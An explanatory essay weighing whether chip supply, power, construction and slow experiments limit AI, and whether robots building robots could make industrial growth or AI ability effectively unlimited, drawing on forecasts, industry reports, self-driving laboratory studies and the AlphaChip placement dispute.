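# Physical manufacturing and robotics as the limit on AI, and whether AI becomes unlimited once that limit is removed

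## What exactly is being claimed, and where does the idea come from?

An AI system is software, so a company that has trained one can run millions of copies at once if it has enough chips. Factories, power stations and laboratories take longer to multiply, because builders must clear a site, pour foundations, connect a power supply and install machines that other factories have to make. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar draw this contrast in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They think that even after engineers perfected a humanoid robot, industry would need years to make millions of them.

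AI depends on slow physical processes both to run and to produce much of what people want from it. It needs chips and electricity, and medicines, houses and cheaper energy take physical work as well as thought. Some researchers and company heads expect AI to remove this limit. They expect AI systems to control machines that build more machines, making physical output grow far faster than it ever has. A few go further and describe an economy with almost no limit.

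Two feedback loops are easy to confuse. In an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, AI improves AI, so AI ability rises very fast. In an industrial explosion, automated machines build more machines, so physical output rises very fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial loop to start later and run more slowly at first. Office work leaves documents and meeting notes for an AI to learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. By their figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robots, they guess at a doubling every one to four years. Each turn of the industrial loop also takes longer, because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

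An industrial explosion does not require an intelligence explosion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) assumes no superintelligence or new technology, only AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. He reasons that an economy able to build its own workers can grow by building more of them, without new ideas. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill even argue, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

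### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Physical work limits what AI can achieve. For Binder the main brake on production has always been labour: machines can become as cheap as you like, but nobody can manufacture more workers. Davidson and Hadshar add that some research has to wait for the equipment to run experiments. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likewise counts the speed of the physical world among the limits on AI.
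2. AI will be able to design and control machines that do this work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already need real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and that the same skills would let it operate machinery.
3. Those machines can make everything they need, including more machines. The thing that reproduces is a whole set of factories. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that any single robot could copy itself, and they picture factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, an arrangement that a NASA study group had already examined in 1980.
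4. The loop runs fast. Binder, and Davidson and Hadshar more tentatively, put the early doubling time in the region of a year.
5. The output feeds back into AI. Automated industry builds chip plants and power stations, and AI developers use the extra computing power to run more copies and train larger models.
6. No ceiling comes early. Output can double many times before energy, materials or space run short.

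The argument depends on several claims, and the consequences of being wrong differ from one to the next. If the loop were slow, the same future would arrive later. If the extra chips and power did little for AI, people would still get the steel and the houses, but not smarter machines. A single exception to the claim that machines can make everything they need could hold back the whole process. Suppose automated factories could make everything except the tools that print circuits onto chips. Because robots need chips, the robot population could then grow no faster than the supply of those tools, whatever happened elsewhere. The claim about design and control covers two skills that AI may not acquire at the same time. An AI could be an excellent engineer on paper years before it could thread a cable through a housing.

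### Three meanings of "unlimited"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "unlimited", which can mean that output no longer depends on the number of workers, that growth keeps accelerating, or that AI's abilities have no upper limit. The first two meanings can be distinguished with simple arithmetic.

A quantity growing at a continuous rate *g* per year multiplies by e^(*gt*) in *t* years, so it doubles in ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.69/*g*, years. An economy growing at 0.69 per year therefore doubles every year, and in ten years its output grows about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, one doubling takes 23 years and the same thousandfold increase takes 230.

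Freeing output from the number of workers could be enough to move an economy from the slow case to the fast one. Today a firm that doubles its machines also needs more people to run them, so extra machines soon stop being worth buying. Under full automation, where machines do every task that production requires, the firm can build more machines to do that work instead. Growth then depends on how quickly the machines can copy themselves. That is an enormous change, but output is still finite at every date.

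If robots build more robots without any improvement in technology, the growth rate stays constant. An economy that doubles every year for ten years has the same growth rate in the tenth year as in the first. Davidson and Hadshar look to better technology to raise the rate. If improvements make robots twice as easy to build, the rate doubles. If each doubling took half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), output would become infinite after two years. No physical process can do that, so a model of this kind has to fail at some point, and the argument is about how far growth gets before then.

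The claim that AI's ability has no ceiling is about what AI can do, while the other two claims are about how much gets made. A thousand times as many chips would run a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, but if one copy can't solve a problem, a thousand copies may also be unable to. Even if industrial output keeps doubling for a long time, that may not show whether more computing power produces a mind that can solve the problem. Inferring unlimited ability from growing output requires a further premise about how extra computing power affects ability.

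### Where the idea comes from

The logical core of the idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1948 lecture, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. A machine that builds from a plan must carry the plan, and if the plan had to include a plan of itself, the regress would never end. Von Neumann avoided this regress with three components and a coded description. A constructor builds whatever machine the description specifies. A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and places the duplicate inside the new machine. If the description specifies these three components, the assembly produces a complete copy of itself, including the description.

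Von Neumann proved that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction. He did not show that an industry could reproduce itself, because his machine only had to pick ready-made parts from a reservoir and join them, without mining ore or making bearings. He admitted in later lectures that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown away half of the problem, and possibly the more important half. The premise that machines can make everything they need is largely a claim about making those parts.

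The engineer Eric Drexler applied the idea at the molecular scale in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", machines small enough to build things by placing molecules one at a time, and imagined one that could copy itself in a thousand seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that the copies would outweigh the Earth in under two days, but noted that the raw materials would run out long before then.

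The economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) uses a fairly standard growth model, without molecular machines, in which computers gradually take over human jobs. While computers do only a few jobs, they make the remaining human workers more valuable, so wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, their effect as substitutes for workers can outweigh this, and wages can fall along with computer prices while the economy grows at least ten times faster than before. Hanson's contribution was to treat intelligent labour as something an economy can manufacture, as Binder does with industrial data.

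Researcher Carl Shulman joined the two loops in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. He described AI first speeding up AI research, then directing people and existing factories, including car plants, to build robots that build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar named this second loop in May 2025 and divided it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and other machines replace those workers in fully autonomous factories. In the third, very small machines take over, which is close to what Drexler had imagined.

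### Who claims how much

Binder makes the narrowest claim of the recent writers. He argues that output will stop depending on the number of workers, and he computes a steady growth rate from the production methods of 2017. He expects technology to improve after a few doublings and to change production "more radically still", but his argument does not depend on this. It requires cheap, competent robots but not superintelligence.

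Davidson and Hadshar also expect acceleration. They think the stock of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, based on animal populations: fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They also set a ceiling at the number of robots that the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. They describe their note as rough and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

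Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the idea to a far larger audience in June 2025 with *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off" (Altman, 2025). He reasoned that people might have to make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", but if those robots could then run the entire supply chain, from digging up minerals to driving trucks and staffing factories, they could build more robots. These could build chip plants and data centres, and progress would then be "quite different". Altman covers self-reproducing industry and its feedback into AI in one sentence, without estimating how long a cycle takes or arguing that a million humanoids could run a chip supply chain. He predicts that technological progress will keep accelerating, but he is more careful about ability: "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence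 we can go." He expects the price of intelligence to fall to near the price of electricity, so even his cost forecast has a physical limit. Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow, or at least slowish, takeoff, the term for the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

Elon Musk comes closest to the strong claim about output. In February 2026 he wrote that Optimus, the humanoid robot his company Tesla is developing, would be "the first Von Neumann machine", able to build a civilisation by itself on any viable planet, according to Finviz. This is the most extreme form of the self-reproduction premise, with one model of robot replacing a network of factories. In a July interview with *The Economist*, he predicted an almost unlimited economy in which money would no longer matter by 2036, according to Adevărul's *Predicțiile lui Elon Musk despre viitor*. NDTV Profit's *Money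 Won't Matter In 2036, Elon Musk Makes Bold Claim; Explains Why* quotes his reason, that robots and AI would provide "more goods and services than any human could possibly consume".

"Unlimited" here means more than people want, which is much easier to reach than endless growth but may still be hard. Speaking to a G20 meeting on 1 September 2026, Musk said that general-purpose robots could multiply world output by ten or more, according to OKdiario's *Elon Musk, CEO de Tesla (55 años)*. Binder reckons that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting extras such as custom-built mansions or round-the-clock care. Musk was counting economic value and Binder physical goods, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a tenfold increase looks too small to satisfy everyone.

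Musk's robot forecasts do not describe endless acceleration either. He told China Media Group in September that there would be a billion humanoids within ten years, about 10 billion within 15 and perhaps 100 billion within 20, according to Al Bayan's *«مليار روبوت خلال عقد».. ماسك يتخيل اقتصاداً لا يحتاج إلى المال*. From year ten to year 20, that is a constant growth rate, with the number of robots doubling every 18 months. Growth before then would have to be faster. Forethought put the number of humanoids ever made at under 100,000 in May 2025, so reaching a billion by 2036 would take at least 13 doublings, about one every ten months.

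Musk has also been more cautious about the near term than his ten-year figures suggest. At the G20 meeting he warned of a shortage of at least 15 gigawatts of electricity for AI chips in 2027, in effect accepting that physical supply limits AI today. In January he had said that early production of Optimus would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). His record also gives reason to doubt his dates. In April 2025 he promised thousands of robots at work in Tesla's factories that year, OKdiario noted, but in July 2026 the company was still installing its first production lines for them.

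Tesla had started producing its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, by October 2026 and aimed to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). On that month's earnings call, Musk described Optimus's growth as an S curve with a shallow start, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, but an S curve also flattens at the top.

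## Which physical steps hold AI back today?

Robots would need the same supplies as the AI that controls them. The memory maker Micron estimates that a humanoid robot could need 200 gigabytes or more of working memory (TechRadar, *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'. Memory crisis could last until 2030*, 2026). In 2026 the world's factories cannot make enough memory even for data centres alone. The machines that print chips are also scarce, and electricity may soon be.

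Delays in this chain come from physics, capacity or regulation. Adding people or machines does not shorten a physical delay, such as the hours a chemical reaction takes, but better ideas can sometimes avoid it. In a capacity delay, customers queue because there are too few machines, factories or skilled workers. Machines that built more machines would directly shorten these queues. Regulatory delays come from permits and approvals. AI can prepare a permit application in minutes, but an official or a court still has to decide it.

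### Chip-making machines and factories

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. It shipped 44 of the standard model in 2025 and planned about 65 for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would add 30% to this capacity in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to roughly 110 machines a year. At that pace, output would double every 2.6 years. By October, the company had warned that even this expansion would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028.

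Customers wait more than a year for an EUV machine, but most of that time is spent in the queue. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time to build and test one from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. It is doing this by testing less and by giving production the clean-room space that research teams had used. At least a quarter of the old build time was therefore not physically necessary. If the same space produces a machine every 15 or 16 weeks instead of every 22, output rises by about 40% without a new building, provided parts suppliers keep up.

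Chip factories, or fabs, take longer. In an answer reproduced by SemiWiki, C.C. Wei, head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told analysts that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. For a new manufacturing process, developing it, building the fab and raising output takes five to seven years in total, he said in July on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei doubts that money can shorten these times much. He argued that customers need two or three years just to learn to design a complex chip for a new process, in remarks reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*.

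Even so, TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027. In October it also announced an extra fab in Tainan that should be producing in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). That is less than two years after the announcement, but TSMC may have started work earlier, and it already makes chips of that generation in Tainan.

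Samsung's P5 memory plant in South Korea shows more clearly which steps take the most time. The company cut about six months from the schedule and was bringing in tens of thousands of construction workers, according to a March report on SemiWiki (2026). It expected to finish the building in the first half of 2027 but not to begin mass production until late 2028. Robots could help with the construction, where labour is clearly a constraint. They would help less during the year or more that follows, when engineers install the equipment and adjust it until enough of the chips work. To test each adjustment, engineers must run wafers through hundreds of steps, which takes weeks or months.

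Chipmakers can add capacity faster by converting existing factories than by building new ones. TSMC is converting equipment from an older process to a newer one, and ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. Samsung plans to raise output at a plant in Xi'an, China, from about 10,000 wafers a month to 50,000 within a year, according to Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in promoting investment in China, and the plant makes storage chips rather than the working memory that AI processors need most. Conversion is also limited by the number of old production lines left to convert.

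TSMC and ASML seem to disagree about how tight the supply of machines is. In July TSMC foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, because it books equipment well in advance. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that TSMC might get 38 EUV machines in 2027 against demand for about 45 (LaPedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). Both accounts could be right if TSMC had already cut its plans to fit the number of machines it expected.

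### Memory

AI processors work on data held in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM chips mounted close to the processor. DRAM is the working memory found in every computer. On 28 October 2026 SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030. It had already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The company blamed the difficulty of the most advanced processes and the time needed to build new plants. Samsung had told investors in April that it was meeting a record low share of demand and that shortages would continue through at least 2027, according to *Samsung and SK Hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together control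 well over 90% of the DRAM market.

The size of the DRAM shortage is unclear. Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* reports that production is growing by 7.5% a year but needs to grow by 12% to keep up with demand. If supply and demand started level, two years at those rates would leave supply about 8% short, not 40%. The 60% in the title may be the ratio of the two growth rates, since 7.5 is roughly 60% of 12. it-daily's *DRAM Shortage Looms as Major Memory Makers Reportedly Sell Out 2027 Capacity* cites unnamed sources who say all three makers have sold their entire 2027 output. Memory makers also have a reason to overstate future demand, as TechRadar points out. Still, customers are signing contracts years ahead, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected plentiful supply.

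Part of this delay is a business decision. SK Hynix doesn't seem short of money. It will spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026 and plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from a one-off investment gain. But memory makers have reason to be careful. Samsung put off building P5 during the last slump, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, raises the risk that today's shortage will end in overcapacity. Companies have to predict whether a plant that opens in 2029 will have enough customers then. Automated construction would make plants cheaper to build and let companies commit to them later, but they would still be guessing at demand.

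### Packaging, power and construction

Before a processor can use its memory, a packaging plant has to mount the two side by side on a shared base. Most AI chips use TSMC's version, called CoWoS. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that demand for CoWoS remained strong in October and that TSMC promised enough capacity without giving a figure. TSMC is setting aside 10% to 20% of its $60–64 billion investment budget for 2026 for packaging, testing and related work. Packages are also getting bigger, so packaging capacity must grow faster than the number of packages. TSMC already makes them at five times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing versions at nine and 14 times that area. Packaging delays come mainly from limited capacity, which more plants and equipment would relieve.

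The finished chips need a building and a power supply. A large data centre may require new transmission lines, transformers made to order and the grid operator's agreement to connect it. A company that generates its own electricity can avoid some of this, but it has to queue for gas turbines. The shortages of transformers and turbines are mostly problems of manufacturing capacity, which automated factories could ease. Grid connections depend on both capacity and regulation, because engineers must check that the network can carry the load and authorities must approve the route of any new line. AI could do the engineering studies quickly, but landowners could still object to the route.

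The evidence on power in 2026 is mixed. Musk warned of a 15-gigawatt shortfall, which is about the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. TSMC, which would lose sales if its customers could not power their chips, sent teams to the United States to inspect data-centre construction and power supplies. Wei said the feedback was good and cloud companies were ready, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Tesla sells batteries for power grids and TSMC sells the chips. Investors have been less confident than Wei. Ganglani reports that fears about construction bottlenecks and poor returns helped to halve SK Hynix's share price from its mid-year peak. But companies reserving memory for 2028 presumably expect to have the electricity to run it.

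### Research that has to wait

More chips would not speed up every kind of work. A biologist has to grow cells and watch them to find out whether a compound kills a tumour, and an engineer has to age a plastic seal to find out whether it will last ten years.

Dario Amodei set out a way of thinking about such delays in 2024. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour, meaning the extra output from one more worker. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer scientist. He lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

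- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people all take time, and experiments often have to follow one another because each depends on the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Small errors grow so fast in a chaotic system that even a very powerful AI could predict it only slightly further ahead.
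- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, clinical-trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei does not regard most of these limits as permanent. He expects them to hold AI back heavily at first, but less as it finds ways around them, although physical laws stay fixed. Researchers with better ideas might replace an animal experiment with a test on cells, or build an instrument that supplies the missing data. Engineers already speed up tests of how materials age by heating them. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed for every 10°C rise in temperature, so a seal kept 50°C hotter than normal may age about 32 times faster, which fits ten years of ageing into less than four months. The shortcut fails if the heat causes damage that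 would never occur in normal use, and finding that out takes a slower test.

Medicine has some of the longest waits. According to Amodei, growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months and human trials years. But he argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The COVID vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Better drugs could therefore shorten delays that look physical or regulatory. Some trials would still be long, because a treatment meant to slow ageing may take decades to show its full effect.

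Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His evidence is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that some came long after they were possible. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to put it to use. This example is weaker than it looks, because a missing step always seems obvious afterwards, and biologists needed many sequenced genomes to work out what the system did. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, since some experiments have to be repeated and each takes time. One participant in an online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how anyone could be confident that such delays were unavoidable. Nobody can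 be, but those who predict the faster pace should say which experiments would become unnecessary.

### How much faster thinking can help

A formula from computing shows what is at stake. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning, now called Amdahl's law, applies to a project that mixes thinking with physical work. Let *p* be the share of the project's time that goes on physical work, *k* the factor by which AI speeds up the thinking, and *h* the factor by which anything speeds up the physical work. The whole project then goes faster by

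S = 1 / (*p*/*h* + (1 − *p*)/*k*)

A ten-year project with three years of physical work has a *p* of 0.3. If the thinking becomes instantaneous and the physical work stays the same, the project still takes three years, a speed-up of 3.3 times. If the physical work also takes half as long, the project takes 18 months, a speed-up of 6.7 times.

Thinking ten times faster speeds up this project 2.7 times, and making thinking instantaneous would add little more. Halving the physical time instead would raise the speed-up to 4.5. Even instantaneous thinking would not achieve the tenfold compression that Amodei predicts unless the physical work also went more than three times faster.

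The formula gives a smaller speedup for chip-making. If building a fab and raising its output take three years of a five-year TSMC cycle, or five years of a seven-year one, then instantaneous design would speed up the cycle by only 1.4 to 1.7 times. This range is rough because the stages overlap.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of steps, but AI can shorten the list. A good simulation can remove an experiment, and a better guess can make the third prototype work instead of the tenth. How often AI can eliminate physical steps matters more than how fast it thinks. The law also describes how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. A thousand laboratories, if built, could test a thousand drugs in the time one laboratory takes to test a single drug.

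### Why AI has kept improving anyway

None of these limits has stopped AI from improving quickly. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities behind the public swings between excitement and gloom. He thought AI might be one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Lockwood is more wary of the smooth curve. He compares it to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which the industry maintained partly by reinterpreting it.

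Supply can grow fast even during a shortage. ASML's planned output of EUV machines rose by almost half between 2025 and 2026, and TSMC expects its 2026 revenue to grow by about 44%, though revenue also reflects higher prices. So far, the physical supply chain has limited how fast AI expands but has not stopped it from expanding.

Developers can also get more from each chip. Chips made with TSMC's next process, due in volume in 2028, will run 10% to 15% faster than those made with its current best process at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, a developer could do eight times as much with the same stock of chips after three years. That rate might not last without more chips, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments.

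## How far can AI design and automated laboratories shorten the work?

AI can shorten physical work by making some of it unnecessary and by running the rest with fewer pauses. Before anyone builds anything, software can propose designs, simulate how they would behave and pick the most informative one to test. In a working factory, it can adjust the machines' settings. Engineers have long used computers for each of these jobs. More recently, they have connected the software to robots in what researchers call self-driving laboratories, where the software uses the result of one experiment to choose the next without a person in between.

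### One turn of the loop

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and baking them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe its cycle:

1. **Choose a target.** Researchers pick compounds from databases that list which crystals should be stable, according to calculations of their energy.
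2. **Propose a recipe.** A model trained on 33,343 published procedures looks for known materials similar to the target and borrows their ingredients. A second model suggests a temperature.
3. **Make it.** Robots weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol for nine minutes, dry the slurry and load up to eight samples into each of four furnaces. A furnace warms by 2°C a minute to 300°C, then by 15°C a minute to the chosen temperature. It stays there for four hours and then cools.
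4. **Measure it.** A robot grinds the product, and an instrument scans it with X-rays for eight minutes. The pattern shows which crystals the powder contains.
5. **Update.** If the target makes up less than half of the powder, an algorithm works out which ingredients reacted in an unhelpful way and chooses others.

A powder baked at 1,000°C takes about three hours to heat up and then stays at that temperature for another four, before any cooling. A better recipe model cannot shorten those seven hours. The slow warm-up gives some ingredients time to react before they evaporate, and Szymanski and colleagues think holding the samples at temperature for longer would have made them purer. More furnaces would let the laboratory bake more samples at once. With four furnaces, it tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day.

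Changing the chemistry can shorten the work more than faster reasoning can. In May 2026 researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University described PoLARIS, a laboratory that runs reactions inside small flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours while making lead-free nanomaterials brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026). That is more than ten times the A-Lab's daily rate, presumably because droplets react in minutes. But the method doesn't help with materials that need hours in a furnace.

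The A-Lab's algorithm also saved time by skipping experiments. If a new recipe produced the same intermediate compounds as an earlier one, the algorithm could infer the rest of the reaction. This ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets. Even so, recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36 materials the laboratory made, and the algorithm found recipes for the other six after such recipes had failed.

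People still loaded powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with equipment faults, which occurred at an average rate of 3.9% over a year and a half. Two more targets formed only after researchers reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures. Handing more of this work to AI also has risks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment or create a hazard, which makes it a more serious error than a false sentence from a language model.

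### Were the materials new?

The A-Lab paper first claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known compounds that were disordered versions of the predicted crystals. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share positions at random instead of each having its own. Chemists had already reported most of the remaining third.

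In an *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues replied that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four that X-rays alone could not identify, which left 36 successes from 57 targets. They still count a disordered version of a target as a success, but Leeman and colleagues do not. The A-Lab is therefore good evidence that robots can run a long series of syntheses with little help, but not that they can discover materials.

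A stricter test suggests that the predictions themselves are a large part of the problem. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and counted a success only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly passed. A fourth formed a new ordered structure, though not the predicted one, and ten came out disordered.

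Other groups' results vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that one team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, while another made none of 15. The successful team worked within a single, well-understood chemical family, which may explain the difference. If so, predictions work best where the chemistry is already well understood, and an AI searching for something radically different would need more experiments.

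Better software could prevent some of the failures. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's formula alone. It put that chance at 20% or less for the three clear successes and above 50% for nine of the ten disordered compounds. A laboratory that used this filter first would have skipped most of the disordered compounds. But several compounds with a predicted chance of disorder of 3% or less still failed, because the ingredients separated into other compounds.

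### How many experiments can an algorithm save?

Choosing experiments well does reduce the number needed. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed studies that measured the saving with an acceleration factor:

AF = *n*(reference) / *n*(algorithm)

Here *n* is the number of experiments that each method needs to reach the same performance. The reported factors ran from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The advantage tended to grow with the number of variables, because a random search is less likely to find good results in a large space. AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material*, an article about the automated laboratories at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, says they could make discovery tens to hundreds of times faster, but only the top of the measured range is that high.

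Even the median of 6 overstates the algorithms' advantage over chemists, because most of the studies compared them with random sampling, and few chemists pick experiments at random. Most also tested the algorithms on results from finished experiments instead of running new ones. One of the few comparisons with people used a simple model with temperature as the only variable. Experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best setting, and the algorithm needed ten. Another compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a harder problem with ten variables. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken their average by the 15th. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

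An algorithm that reduces the number of experiments does not always save time. Suppose a random search needs 60 experiments, an algorithm needs ten, and each experiment takes a day. The algorithm saves 50 days in a laboratory with one furnace. But a laboratory with 60 furnaces could run the whole random search in a day, while an algorithm that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment would still take ten. In practice, algorithms can choose experiments in batches, but they then have less information for each choice. If automated industry made equipment very cheap, laboratories would therefore have less need for such algorithms.

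People can also improve the algorithm's choices. The software for Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne, alerts researchers when progress slows and lets them change the strategy. Working this way, a team made a polymer that conducted ions and electrons 150% better than those made with the previous leading technique, according to the University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*. The team has not yet turned the material into a commercial device.

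### The dispute over chip layout

Chip design looks easier for AI, because designers can do nearly all of it on a computer. One task is to place a chip's large blocks, such as its memory, so that the wires between them stay short and signals arrive on time. In 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that it had trained an AI to do this with reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns from a score. The team said the system, later named AlphaChip, produced layouts at least as good as human experts' in under six hours.

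*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) compared AlphaChip with human layouts, commercial software and simulated annealing. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help, but early on it also accepts some harmful ones so that it does not get stuck. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), the Google team criticized an earlier version of the comparison, objecting that the researchers had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, had given it too little computing power and had tested it on outdated manufacturing technologies.

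Cheng and colleagues answered by using Google's own pre-trained model, doubling the suggested number of training rounds and adding designs for a modern process. On a test circuit that Google had published, annealing reached a slightly better score in 11 hours on 80 processor threads, while AlphaChip took 55 hours on eight graphics processors and 576 threads. AlphaChip scored slightly better on one much larger design. But the results do not support the original claim of a clear advance over older methods, and by November 2025 Google had still not released everything needed to reproduce it.

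The score was also a poor guide to the finished design. Among 30 good layouts, its rank correlation with final wire length was 0.40, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Its correlation with the worst signal delay was only 0.05. An AI can therefore spend days improving the score without making the chip faster.

None of this gets a chip to a customer much sooner. A commercial program laid out the same test circuit in about a minute, with shorter wires but a worse score. Customers still face the two or three years of learning that TSMC's C.C. Wei described, and then the factory has to make the chip. A better layout could still be valuable, because even a small cut in power use adds up over millions of chips.

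### Candidates are not products

After an algorithm suggests a material, it must go through several more stages before people can use it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between candidates that exist only in a computer, syntheses that a laboratory has carried out, and materials whose identity the laboratory has confirmed. The material must then work reliably in a product at a reasonable cost. Google DeepMind's GNoME project greatly expanded the list of predicted crystals, but the materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that its candidates were at once new, credible and useful.

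AI is moving fastest at the start of this sequence. *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (WashU, 2026) reports that AI agents at Washington University in St. Louis started with about 4,000 ways of altering a family of porous crystals and found ten that should draw water from the air better than the best aluminium-based materials. All ten results come from simulations, and Zhiling Zheng, who led the work, said that most bench chemists are more interested in making the materials. Milad Abolhasani, a researcher at North Carolina State, argued in *Science* in August 2026 that algorithms now suggest recipes faster than laboratories can test them. If a laboratory already has a backlog, more suggestions will help only if they are also better.

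Companies hope to cover every step from design to manufacturing. According to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), one such company is Radical AI, a New York firm founded in 2024 that can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day. That is fast for alloys, but a jet-engine maker would still have to find out how an alloy cracks after thousands of hours of heat and stress.

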